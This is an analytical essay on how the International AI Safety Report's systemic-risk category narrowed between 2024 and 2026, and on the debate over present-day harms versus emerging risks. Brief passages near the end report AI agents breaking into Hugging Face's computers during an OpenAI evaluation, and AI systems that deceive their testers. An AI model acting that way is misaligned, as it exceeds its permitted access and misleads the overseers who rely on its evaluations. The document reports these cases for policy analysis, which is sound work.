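# What the International AI Safety Report counts as a systemic risk, and what it leaves out

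## The report and its systemic risk category from 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people might manage those risks. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The report is intended for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations.

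The report has three editions. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) was an interim version, published in May for a summit in Seoul. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, followed in January, shortly before a summit in Paris. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February, ahead of a summit in India. It is officially the second report, since the interim version does not count. The number of contributors grew from 75 to 96 to more than 100 across the three editions.

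All three editions deal only with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2025 edition gives the fullest definition. An AI model, the trained mathematical core of a product, is general-purpose if it can do many kinds of task or if developers can adapt it to do so. An AI system, the product that people actually use, is general-purpose if it runs on such a model. The tasks may all lie in one field, so AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, qualifies. The report excludes narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, and therefore omits a good deal of AI harm, including biased decisions by specialised hiring software. It also excludes lethal autonomous weapons, which it leaves to other forums.

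The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as fraud with cloned voices or help with a cyberattack. Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended, from invented medical advice to a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and job losses are the standard example. The systemic group has changed the most, from six topics in 2024 and 2025 to two in 2026, only one of which was among the original six.

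### Who writes and reviews it

Governments asked for the report, but a team of more than thirty people, under Bengio and the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, drafted the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues explain that the team had full discretion over the content. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

Review takes place in two rounds. Outside specialists first read early drafts. The writers then send a consolidated draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations, and to a group of senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. Companies and civil society organisations comment on the same draft. In 2026, these were 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and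 Microsoft, and 30 civil society organisations, including the American think tank RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. Outside review was much more limited in May 2024, when Bengio acknowledged comments from five UK-based organisations and no companies. The writers consider all the feedback and adopt what they find appropriate.

The panel's part in choosing the topics is less clear. In 2024 Bengio thanked its members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later comments on the full draft. For 2026 Bengio and colleagues say the panel provided "technical feedback only", though that phrase may refer only to the drafting stage. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the narrower scope of 2026 to "extensive consultation" but doesn't name the people consulted, an omission that matters if the choice of topics is partly political. The panel's membership also changed. The United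 States had a nominee, Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, in 2024 and 2025, but has none on the 2026 list, which includes 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD.

### The evidence dilemma

Much of the reasoning about scope rests on what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act before the evidence is firm may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or even harmful, but if they wait, the harm may come first. Bengio illustrated the problem in 2025 with students who cheat using AI, a risk that went from negligible to widespread within a year. Preparing for a risk that grows this suddenly is more useful than reacting to it, but nobody can be sure beforehand that it will grow. Companies and governments can partly address the dilemma by building early-warning systems, agreeing in advance that particular evidence will trigger a particular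 safeguard, or requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

The 2025 report described the dilemma as a difficulty for policymakers, and the 2026 report also used it to select topics. Bengio and colleagues argue that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, so they restrict the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They write that some of these risks are already causing documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

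### What "systemic" means in each edition

The systemic risks section of the 2024 edition starts with the labour market rather than a definition. The 2025 edition uses a definition from a grants page of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute): "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". Its glossary has a slightly wider definition that also covers the development of AI. The 2026 edition defines systemic risks as those that result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy". The 2025 and 2026 editions both include a warning that the EU's AI Act uses the term in a different sense.

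The two definitions differ more than they appear to. The 2025 definition is close to a catch-all for harms to society that can't be traced to what one particular model can do, which helps explain how copyright and water consumption could be grouped with unemployment. The 2026 definition names a cause, mass deployment, and omits the development stage that the 2025 glossary had included. Read strictly, it would exclude disputes over copying books and pictures to train a model, as well as the electricity used in training, because both precede deployment.

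But the new definition would not exclude much else. A market in which a handful of companies supply everyone is a result of widespread deployment, or at least closely tied to it. The same is true of the electricity used to answer users' daily queries and of leaks of what people type into a chatbot. The list therefore got so short mostly because of the restriction to emerging risks, not because of the new definition.

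| May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | – |
| Market concentration risks and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | – |
| Risks to the environment | Risks to the environment | – |
| Risks to privacy | Risks to privacy | – |
| Copyright infringement | Risks of copyright infringement | – |
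| – | – | Risks to human autonomy |
| *About 9 pages* | *About 39 pages* | *About 12 pages* |

The 2025 edition covers the original six risks at the greatest length. On jobs, Bengio cited an estimate that current AI systems could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The "R&D divide" is the concentration of AI research and development in a few Western countries and China, largely because others cannot afford the computing power. The risk of "single points of failure" is that banks and hospitals could all depend on the same few AI systems, so one bug could disrupt all of them at once. The environmental section covered energy, water and raw materials. The privacy risks were that a model might leak personal details from its training data or its users, and that someone might use AI to infer sensitive facts about a person, although researchers had found no evidence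 of widespread violations. The copyright section covered consent and compensation for people whose work is used in training. Legal uncertainty over copyright had also made companies more secretive about their data, which made outside safety research harder.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 adds newer evidence on labour. It cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment, and several others that found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Human autonomy is a new topic, defined as a capacity for self-rule, which people can lose by letting skills decay, trusting a machine too readily or becoming emotionally dependent on one. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In an experiment with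 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The report also discusses companion chatbots at length. Some have tens of millions of users, and the evidence on whether they make people lonelier is mixed. Nearly all the findings on autonomy concern individual users, which is a little odd for a category about society as a whole.

The page counts in the table come from the contents pages and are not directly comparable across editions, because layout changes how much text fits on a page. Shares within each edition are safer to compare. Systemic risks took up roughly 41% of the pages given to the three groups of risks in 2024, 45% in 2025 and 24% in 2026. The category therefore shrank relative to the other two groups in 2026, and layout cannot account for that. The five topics that disappeared had filled about 30 of the category's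 39 pages in 2025, including 11 on the environment.

### Where the dropped topics went

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". (Bias had been a topic under malfunctions.) The footnote's examples don't include the R&D divide or market concentration, which also lost their sections. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the new edition reviews impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power", but only the first two have a section.

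The report refers readers to other assessments for the broader concerns, in particular to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 covering seven domains, including environmental implications and human rights. Bengio is one of the panel's two co-chairs, and the panel describes the same predicament for policymakers, that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

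Parts of the dropped topics remain in the 2026 edition under other headings. Single points of failure moved to the chapter on risk management, where Bengio and colleagues discuss them among ten challenges for policymakers. The argument there is, if anything, stronger than before. A fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it, and models from separate developers may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. The concern about market power did not move to that chapter. In 2024 Bengio had warned of "greater centralisation of decision-making in a few companies than ever before". The 2026 chapter presents the enormous cost of building a leading model mainly as an obstacle to independent researchers trying to replicate and check the companies' work.

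The treatment of copyright changed in a similar way. The same chapter mentions it in a passage on what developers don't disclose about their training data. The International AI Safety Report notes that this secrecy can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material and makes it harder for auditors to judge how the data affects a model's safety. The passage doesn't mention artists or authors who want to be asked for permission or paid.

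The International AI Safety Report now in effect treats shared dependence on a few models and copyright as risk factors rather than risks. Bengio defined risk factors in 2025 as conditions that can increase the risks of an AI system. This is defensible for shared dependence, which causes harm by making other failures larger. It suits copyright less well, because an author whose work a company has copied without permission has a complaint whether or not any other harm follows.

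Inequality stayed in the category as a short passage in the labour section. Bengio and colleagues say that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital, and they cite an estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. This passage retains the part of the old AI divide that concerns who benefits from AI, but not the part about who gets to build it. The report still notes that the United States produced 64.5% of notable new models in 2024 and China 24.2%, but it now uses these figures to illustrate reliance on a few models.

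Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves too quickly for a yearly publication, so the team has also issued shorter Key Updates between full editions. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. Both came out before the systemic risk category was narrowed to two topics. No update appears to have come out since February 2026, as the department's companion page, *Second key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two. The two-topic category therefore seems to be the current one.

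In arguments over that category, "safety researchers" usually means people who work mainly on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, such as loss of control or help with weapons. "AI-ethics researchers" usually means people who work mainly on harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination and privacy violations. The labels are loose, and some people belong to both groups.

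## The case for keeping present-day harms in the report

The argument for covering present-day harms is older than the International AI Safety Report. It took shape around the Bletchley summit, where the British government focused the agenda on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They accused the government of holding a closed event about remote dangers, when for millions of people the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now". Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, reproduced much of the letter for Connected by Data, a British campaign group that helped coordinate it.

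Trade unions, rights groups and AI-ethics researchers make four main arguments for keeping present-day harms in the report. They say that these harms already have victims, that the evidence for them is better than the evidence for any forecast, and that many of them violate people's rights. They also say that some of these harms get in the way of AI safety research, which gives even people who worry mainly about catastrophe a reason to study them.

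### Victims, evidence and rights

The victims in the open letter are workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, people living under biometric surveillance, and artists squeezed out by a few large technology companies. Some civil society groups did get into the summit, and they made a similar case in a joint statement, described in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They pointed to automated systems that influence workers' pay or decide who receives social benefits. They argued that governments need laws and regulators to deal with these harms, and that without them society will also be unprepared for later ones. Four of the people who signed went on to work on the International AI Safety Report. Chinasa Okolo and Deborah Raji were among its writers in 2024 and 2025 but not 2026, and Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake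 have been senior advisers throughout.

The appeal to victims is weaker as an argument about this report, because most of the examples involve narrow AI, which all three editions exclude. Restoring the topics of 2025 would not bring the dismissed workers or the profiled borrowers into the report. But the distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI is getting harder to defend as general-purpose models are used for the same tasks. Bengio noted in 2025 that organisations were increasingly using them in healthcare and to monitor employees.

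In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) argued that biased outputs are well documented, while mass unemployment and human extinction are difficult or impossible to prove in advance. A definition of safety confined to extreme risks would therefore leave out every AI system that exists. They also disputed the assumption that danger grows with capability. The institute's research suggested that danger depends heavily on where people use a system, so a model far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a hospital or a benefits office. If that is right, frontier capability is a poor basis for deciding what a safety report covers.

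The 2025 edition gives the argument some support. Bengio described six kinds of harm as "already well established": scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable outputs and privacy violations. Evidence of other risks, including large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, was only "gradually emerging". The 2026 edition has sections on all four of these risks but none on bias or privacy, so the selection wasn't based on the strength of the evidence.

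Privacy, however, is a weak example of a well-established harm, because the same edition found no evidence of widespread violations. Its privacy section reports no evidence of any explicit violations and no high-profile leak at a major AI company, even though most jurisdictions require companies to disclose such leaks.

These statements are partly compatible. Experiments have shown that models memorise some of their training data and that users can sometimes extract it, so leaks are clearly possible. But a possible leak is not yet a harm, and the number of victims is unknown. Bengio says the evidence is missing because people often don't know when someone has misused their data, and investigators struggle to trace a leak to its source. This is plausible, but it puts privacy closer to the uncertain risks than to bias, for which the evidence had grown since 2024.

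Campaigners' third argument is that rights protect each person separately, so someone whom the police wrongly single out on an algorithm's advice has a complaint even if the algorithm reduces crime overall. Ranking harms by their total size tends to miss such complaints. Which harms seem significant also depends on who is judging, since some harms fall mainly on particular groups. Davies and Birtwistle point out that fake pornography mostly harms women, and that poor working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-income workers in the global South.

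In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society object to a remark by the physicist Max Tegmark. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark said that other issues will cease to matter once everyone is extinct. They argue that racism against Black people has been a catastrophe in its own right, and that AI safety researchers treat it as mere "bias" because of who suffers it, not because it is less severe.

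The argument from rights applies more strongly to governments than to a scientific review. Researchers can measure how often a language model discriminates, but they can't determine from those measurements what the people affected are owed.

### Copyright and safety research

The 2025 edition connects artists' and publishers' demands for consent and payment to the concerns of people who study loss of control. Developers train models on enormous collections of web pages, which often contain copyrighted books, news articles and pictures. Courts in several countries are still deciding whether this is legal, and in the United States the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft. A company that publishes a list of its training data could help the next plaintiff, and Bengio reports that fear of legal action, especially over copyright, discourages developers from disclosing what they used.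 Outside researchers then have to infer from a model's behaviour how likely it is to produce biased or private material, which they could otherwise estimate from its sources.

Because of the disputes, website owners who don't want AI companies to copy their pages have also begun to block web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. These barriers also obstruct academic researchers, web archives and accessibility tools, and Bengio warns that the barriers may remain after the lawsuits end. Even a company that wants to obey the law will struggle, since around 60% of popular datasets in the most widely used open repositories have missing or incorrect licence information.

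This may be the most persuasive of the four arguments for safety researchers, because it doesn't require them to care about artists. But it justifies covering copyright only as a cause of secrecy, and the 2026 edition still covers it that way.

Other present-day harms may affect safety in similar ways. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could magnify other threats to humanity. It proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research. More concretely, Silva and Oduro point out that safeguards can themselves do harm. Several studies found that filters for toxic language, and the training that makes models behave as developers intend, disadvantage racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers framed these findings as ethics research, so anyone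 who reads only the safety literature could miss this side effect of safety measures.

### Ireland's dissents in 2024

In 2024, members of the Expert Advisory Panel received a near-final draft, and those who still disagreed with it could have their views printed at the end. Bengio printed two objections, both from the Irish member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. They are the only formal objections to any edition.

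The first complaint, from Seoighe, was that the report's tone was too negative. Seoighe thought the language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever people did, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. The complaint has little to do with present-day harms, and someone who wanted a shorter list of risks could have made it too.

Seoighe also objected to the report's scope, asking that future editions assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and that they cover regulation as well as technical remedies. Seoighe called the absence of human rights assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it, "a significant omission". This version of the argument from rights is more practical because scientists would only have to review one more method of reducing risk, not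 rule on anyone's legal claims.

The request seems to have had limited success. No heading in the contents pages of the 2025 or 2026 edition mentions human rights. Bengio and colleagues list human rights among the broader concerns that the 2026 edition leaves to other assessments.

Neither later edition lists a section of differing views in its contents pages, so there is no public record of whether any panel member objected in 2026, when the scope narrowed most. The contributors wrote in 2025 that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", but they did not say who held which view.

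### Other verdicts on the report's scope

Few published assessments address the scope of the International AI Safety Report itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's article and the statement that AI Now joined both predate the first edition. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* is also about the summit, and criticises a guest list with little room for the communities most affected by AI. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a recommendation that government safety institutes should cover "a spectrum of risks and harms". These opinions are about AI safety in general, and one can only guess how they would apply to a particular edition.

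Likely critics may have stayed silent in public partly because they could comment privately as reviewers. The Ada Lovelace Institute commented on all three editions, and the Mozilla Foundation on the last two. The report lists its reviewers but doesn't include their comments.

Comments on the 2024 edition were mild. In the UK government's press release for the launch, Schaake welcomed the report and asked public leaders to "mitigate present day harms such as bias, disinformation and national security risks". Spain's panel member, Nuria Oliver, called it the "most comprehensive and balanced view", according to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. Bengio was more critical, conceding in his closing note that haste had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He promised more on the environment and the global AI divide, and the 2025 edition included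 more on both.

The most direct academic response to that edition was *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which assessed it from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in whole systems, including the people and organisations that run them. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, acknowledged the report's broad scope but objected that it listed risks without discussing whether the list was complete or how it was chosen. Dobbe also thought the proposed remedies too technical, since safety depends on how an organisation uses a model as well as on the model itself. Bengio and colleagues name Dobbe among the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, but they still don't explain in any detail who chose the topics. The criticism arguably applies more strongly to a list of two systemic risks than to a list of six.

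There is little on the 2026 edition beyond the paper by Silva and Oduro. They cite the edition as evidence that the field equates safety with preventing weapons development, cyberattacks and loss of control. They also acknowledge that the edition's three groups of risks are broader than the definition they use in their own analysis. They took that definition from companies' safety frameworks and the research agendas of people in the field.

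### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Many critics add that talk of extreme risks does damage by drawing attention away from existing harms. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested one version of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they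 read about. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate risks, where a negative number would indicate distraction.

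| Study | Participants | Capability (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the increase in the first study remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The one sign of distraction, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants, even those who had just read about extinction, also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

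Discussing present-day harms may also be a better way to interest the public in AI risk than warning of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public engagement. They cite evidence, including their own message tests with 1,063 people, that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

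The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination. But they used five headlines, which may not have the same effect as years of news coverage, and the participants don't set research budgets or write regulations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same reservation, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". Critics of the Bletchley summit were mostly worried about the institutions that set research budgets and write regulations.

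The institutional claim is harder to test because it requires evidence of causation as well as correlation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether talk of existential risk caused the effects that critics blame on it, and whether those effects would distract anyone. A simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the money and concern about existential risk followed. The paper does accept that technology executives could divert attention from current harms by resisting regulation while recommending self-regulation, and that warnings could do the same if they deal only with imaginary future systems and play down existing ones.

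Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, while their number grew from 318 to 1,213. Ethics research thus roughly kept pace with a fast-growing field, which suggests that safety research did not displace it, although it might have grown faster in other circumstances. Most of the new safety papers also did not deal directly with catastrophe. Almost three-quarters were about the inner workings of models, attempts to make them misbehave, or training them to behave as intended, while 1.3% were about biological risk, scheming, dangerous capabilities or keeping control of AI systems.

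Crowding out could more plausibly happen through company policy. Leading developers publish frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards when a model becomes dangerous in specified ways. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are partial exceptions. They argue that the frameworks influence which tests people build, and that the tests influence which research gets funded.

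The two kinds of risk could compete for space in the International AI Safety Report, but the sections on extreme risks did not grow in 2026 by taking space from present-day harms. Loss of control went from ten pages in 2025 to eight in 2026, and biological and chemical weapons went from nine to seven. Even allowing for differences in layout, most of the space that bias, privacy, copyright and the environment had occupied was removed, which made the report shorter.

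## The case for limiting the report to emerging risks

At the front of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues briefly give three reasons for limiting the report to "emerging risks". They argue that expert analysis helps most where uncertainty is greatest, that the governments at Bletchley singled out risks at the frontier, and that other bodies, above all the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, cover the wider concerns. They acknowledge in a footnote that the report leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but they don't argue that these topics are unimportant.

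### Uncertainty

In the foreword, Bengio writes that uncertainty about frontier risks is high and that rigorous analysis "can be especially valuable" there. This is plausible. Judging whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon means weighing conflicting laboratory studies, company tests and theoretical arguments, and a hundred specialists can do that better than a government department can. Finding out how much money people lose to cloned voices mainly requires better statistics. The 2026 edition also has new material that suits questions about emerging risks but would be of little use in, for example, a dispute over licence fees for books. It includes capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to rapid acceleration.

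Events since publication have strengthened the argument. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. That summer, AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the incident combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and it blames neglected cybersecurity as well as training methods. Even so, anyone who waited for a real incident before studying the risk would have been too late to prepare for this one.

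But uncertainty doesn't distinguish the topics the report kept from those it dropped. Bengio and colleagues say there is now "robust empirical evidence" of harms from AI-generated media, and they kept those harms in. The evidence on some of the dropped topics is thin. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the environment among the areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, because nobody measures AI's use of energy, water and minerals in a standard way. On privacy, the 2025 edition could not say how many people had been harmed.

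One could reply that these are different kinds of uncertainty. Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty about electricity use by publishing their consumption, but no disclosure will show how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. The distinction seems reasonable, though Bengio and colleagues don't make it. It also applies better to the environment than to privacy, since nobody knows what future models will be able to infer about people either.

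### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments wrote in their declaration after the 2023 summit that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Bengio and colleagues quote this line and give misuse, control and cybersecurity as examples. They acknowledge that the declaration also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but leave those to others.

The declaration allows a narrow report but hardly requires one. The 2024 and 2025 editions came out of the same summit and still covered privacy, bias and copyright. A strict reading of the passage would also exclude more than Bengio and colleagues did. The frontier risks they cite from it don't include jobs or human autonomy, so a report limited to the cited risks would have no systemic risks section.

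### Whether the rule fits the topics

The most obvious objection is that the 2026 edition still covers harms that are already common, such as fake sexual images of real people. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them, and an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. The tools are often much less advanced than frontier models. They include "nudify" apps, which schoolchildren have used on their classmates, and openly available models whose safeguards a user can remove. The 2026 edition also covers AI companions, which are already in wide use.

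The definition itself offers the best reply, because it depends on where a risk arises, not on when the harm begins. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that some emerging risks are "already materialising, with documented harms". On this reading, fake images and voices belong in the report because better models keep making them more dangerous. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The 2026 edition illustrates the trend in images with four AI-generated pictures of the same university presentation, made between March 2022 and November 2025. The last is far more realistic than the first.

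This works well for fraud, because a fraudster has to fool somebody. It is less convincing for sexual images. Bengio and colleagues point out that some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, is harmful even when it is obviously synthetic, so much of the harm doesn't depend on realism. Companions are a mixed case. Larger models are more persuasive, and long, personal conversations seem to make people easier to persuade, which connects companions to advancing capabilities. But the report also links emotional dependence to products that developers have optimised for engagement, and a company can build such a product with a fairly ordinary model.

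More seriously, a definition broad enough to keep these topics would also bring back some of those that were dropped. The case for including privacy is strong, since a more capable model will presumably be better at inferring sensitive facts about people. AI agents add to the problem because people give them access to their messages and files. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists leaks of memorised personal data among the things that are still hard to check for, and warns about the intimate details that companion apps collect. By contrast, the 2026 edition's section on fake content treats privacy as a drawback of safeguards. Developers could identify AI-made material by logging everything their systems produce, but the logs would record what users had been doing.

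Environmental harm is arguably tied even more closely to frontier AI, since developers improve their leading models partly by using more computing power. According to the UN panel, annual capital spending by the largest cloud companies is projected to rise from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026. Much of that pays for data centres, which need electricity and often water. If "emerging" covers harms that are already happening and that grow with capabilities, it seems to cover environmental harm too.

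Copyright and bias are easier to leave out because neither problem depends on new AI capabilities. A developer can copy a novel without permission to train a very weak model, and an old model can discriminate as readily as a new one. The new edition still mentions bias, but Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) noted that it does so only briefly, in a remark that technical attempts to make AI reflect many people's values may distract from deeper problems such as systematic bias and concentrated wealth.

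The emerging-risks rule, applied evenly, would probably exclude copyright, might exclude bias, and would keep privacy and the environment. One can defend the actual list by reading the rule more loosely. Bengio and colleagues introduce emerging risks under the label "Focus" and reserve "Scope" for the restriction to general-purpose AI, so they may have meant an emphasis rather than a test that every topic had to pass. But a change of emphasis would normally shorten a section, whereas five systemic topics and bias lost theirs altogether, and the report doesn't explain the choice topic by topic.

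### What the UN panel covers

The decision is much easier to defend if another body examines the dropped topics, but the UN panel barely existed when the writers made it. The 2026 edition's planning phase ran from February to July 2025. According to Minkara, writing for the United Nations Information Center in Washington, the UN General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025, and its 40 members began their three-year terms on 12 February 2026. The safety report had come out nine days earlier. The panel was no surprise, because a group of advisers to the UN Secretary-General had recommended it, but in 2025 nobody could have known which topics its members would choose.

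The panel's remit is broad. It must publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can issue thematic briefs in between. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel, like the safety report, doesn't recommend policies. The safety report leaves lethal autonomous weapons to other forums, but the panel doesn't assess them either, because the General Assembly excluded military AI from its remit.

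The Preliminary Report came out on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the members' terms began. It has just under 40 pages before the references, and several of those pages cover benefits in health, education and farming. The table shows what the panel had published on each dropped topic by early December 2026.

| Dropped topic | Coverage by the UN panel |
|---|---|
| Market concentration | A section of its own, with market shares for the most concentrated steps of the supply chain |
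| AI R&D divide | A section of its own, and a thematic brief in November |
| Bias | Short passages on discrimination, and longer ones on neglected languages |
| Privacy | Short passages, mostly on surveillance and mass data collection |
| Environment | A paragraph of findings and another on missing data; a brief is planned |
| Copyright | Two passing mentions |

The two topics missing from the 2026 footnote, market concentration and the R&D divide, have therefore received the best coverage elsewhere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that a single company has 80% or more of the world market at some steps of the supply chain, such as ASML in chip-making machines, TSMC in advanced chip production and NVIDIA in chip design. The panel also counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, and it cites a UN estimate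 that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

The November brief continues this work. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, building a frontier model is only one way for a country to benefit from AI, and specialised applications in health and agriculture have already produced documented results. The panel also found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages that have little training data. A safeguard that companies test only in English may therefore fail in other languages, which makes the divide relevant to the safety report's own subject.

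The panel has covered the other four topics less well. The 2025 edition had 11 pages on the environment, while the panel has so far written roughly two paragraphs, with no estimate of how much energy or water AI uses. On privacy, it writes mainly about governments and businesses watching whole populations, which the 2025 edition covered less fully. It says little about personal data leaking from models, which was one of the main privacy risks in that edition. On bias, the panel says evidence is growing that badly designed or tested systems lead to discrimination, but it writes more about the many languages in which AI works poorly. One of its examples is a machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

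Neither body covers copyright much. The panel mentions "legal clarity on copyrighted training data" as a possible way to attract private investment, and it lists copyright among the areas of law that may need further study. In the first case, it treats copyright as an obstacle for investors, which is nearly the opposite of what authors and artists complain about. Bengio and colleagues could answer that copyright is a matter for courts and legislatures and a scientific panel has little to add. That may be right, but it is a different argument from saying that the UN will cover it.

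The panel also spends much of its time on frontier risks. The Preliminary Report discusses AI systems that deceive their testers, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws, and the danger of losing control of AI agents. In September 2026, the panel chose the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as the subject of its first thematic brief, rather than one of the topics the safety report had dropped. The panel also gives a good deal of attention to fake sexual images and AI companions, the present-day harms that stayed in the safety report. It cites an estimate that people in 11 countries had manipulated images of 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes.

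Some duplication is useful, since two groups of scientists can catch each other's mistakes. But these groups aren't very independent. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were also senior advisers on the report's 2026 edition. The panel cites that edition repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma.

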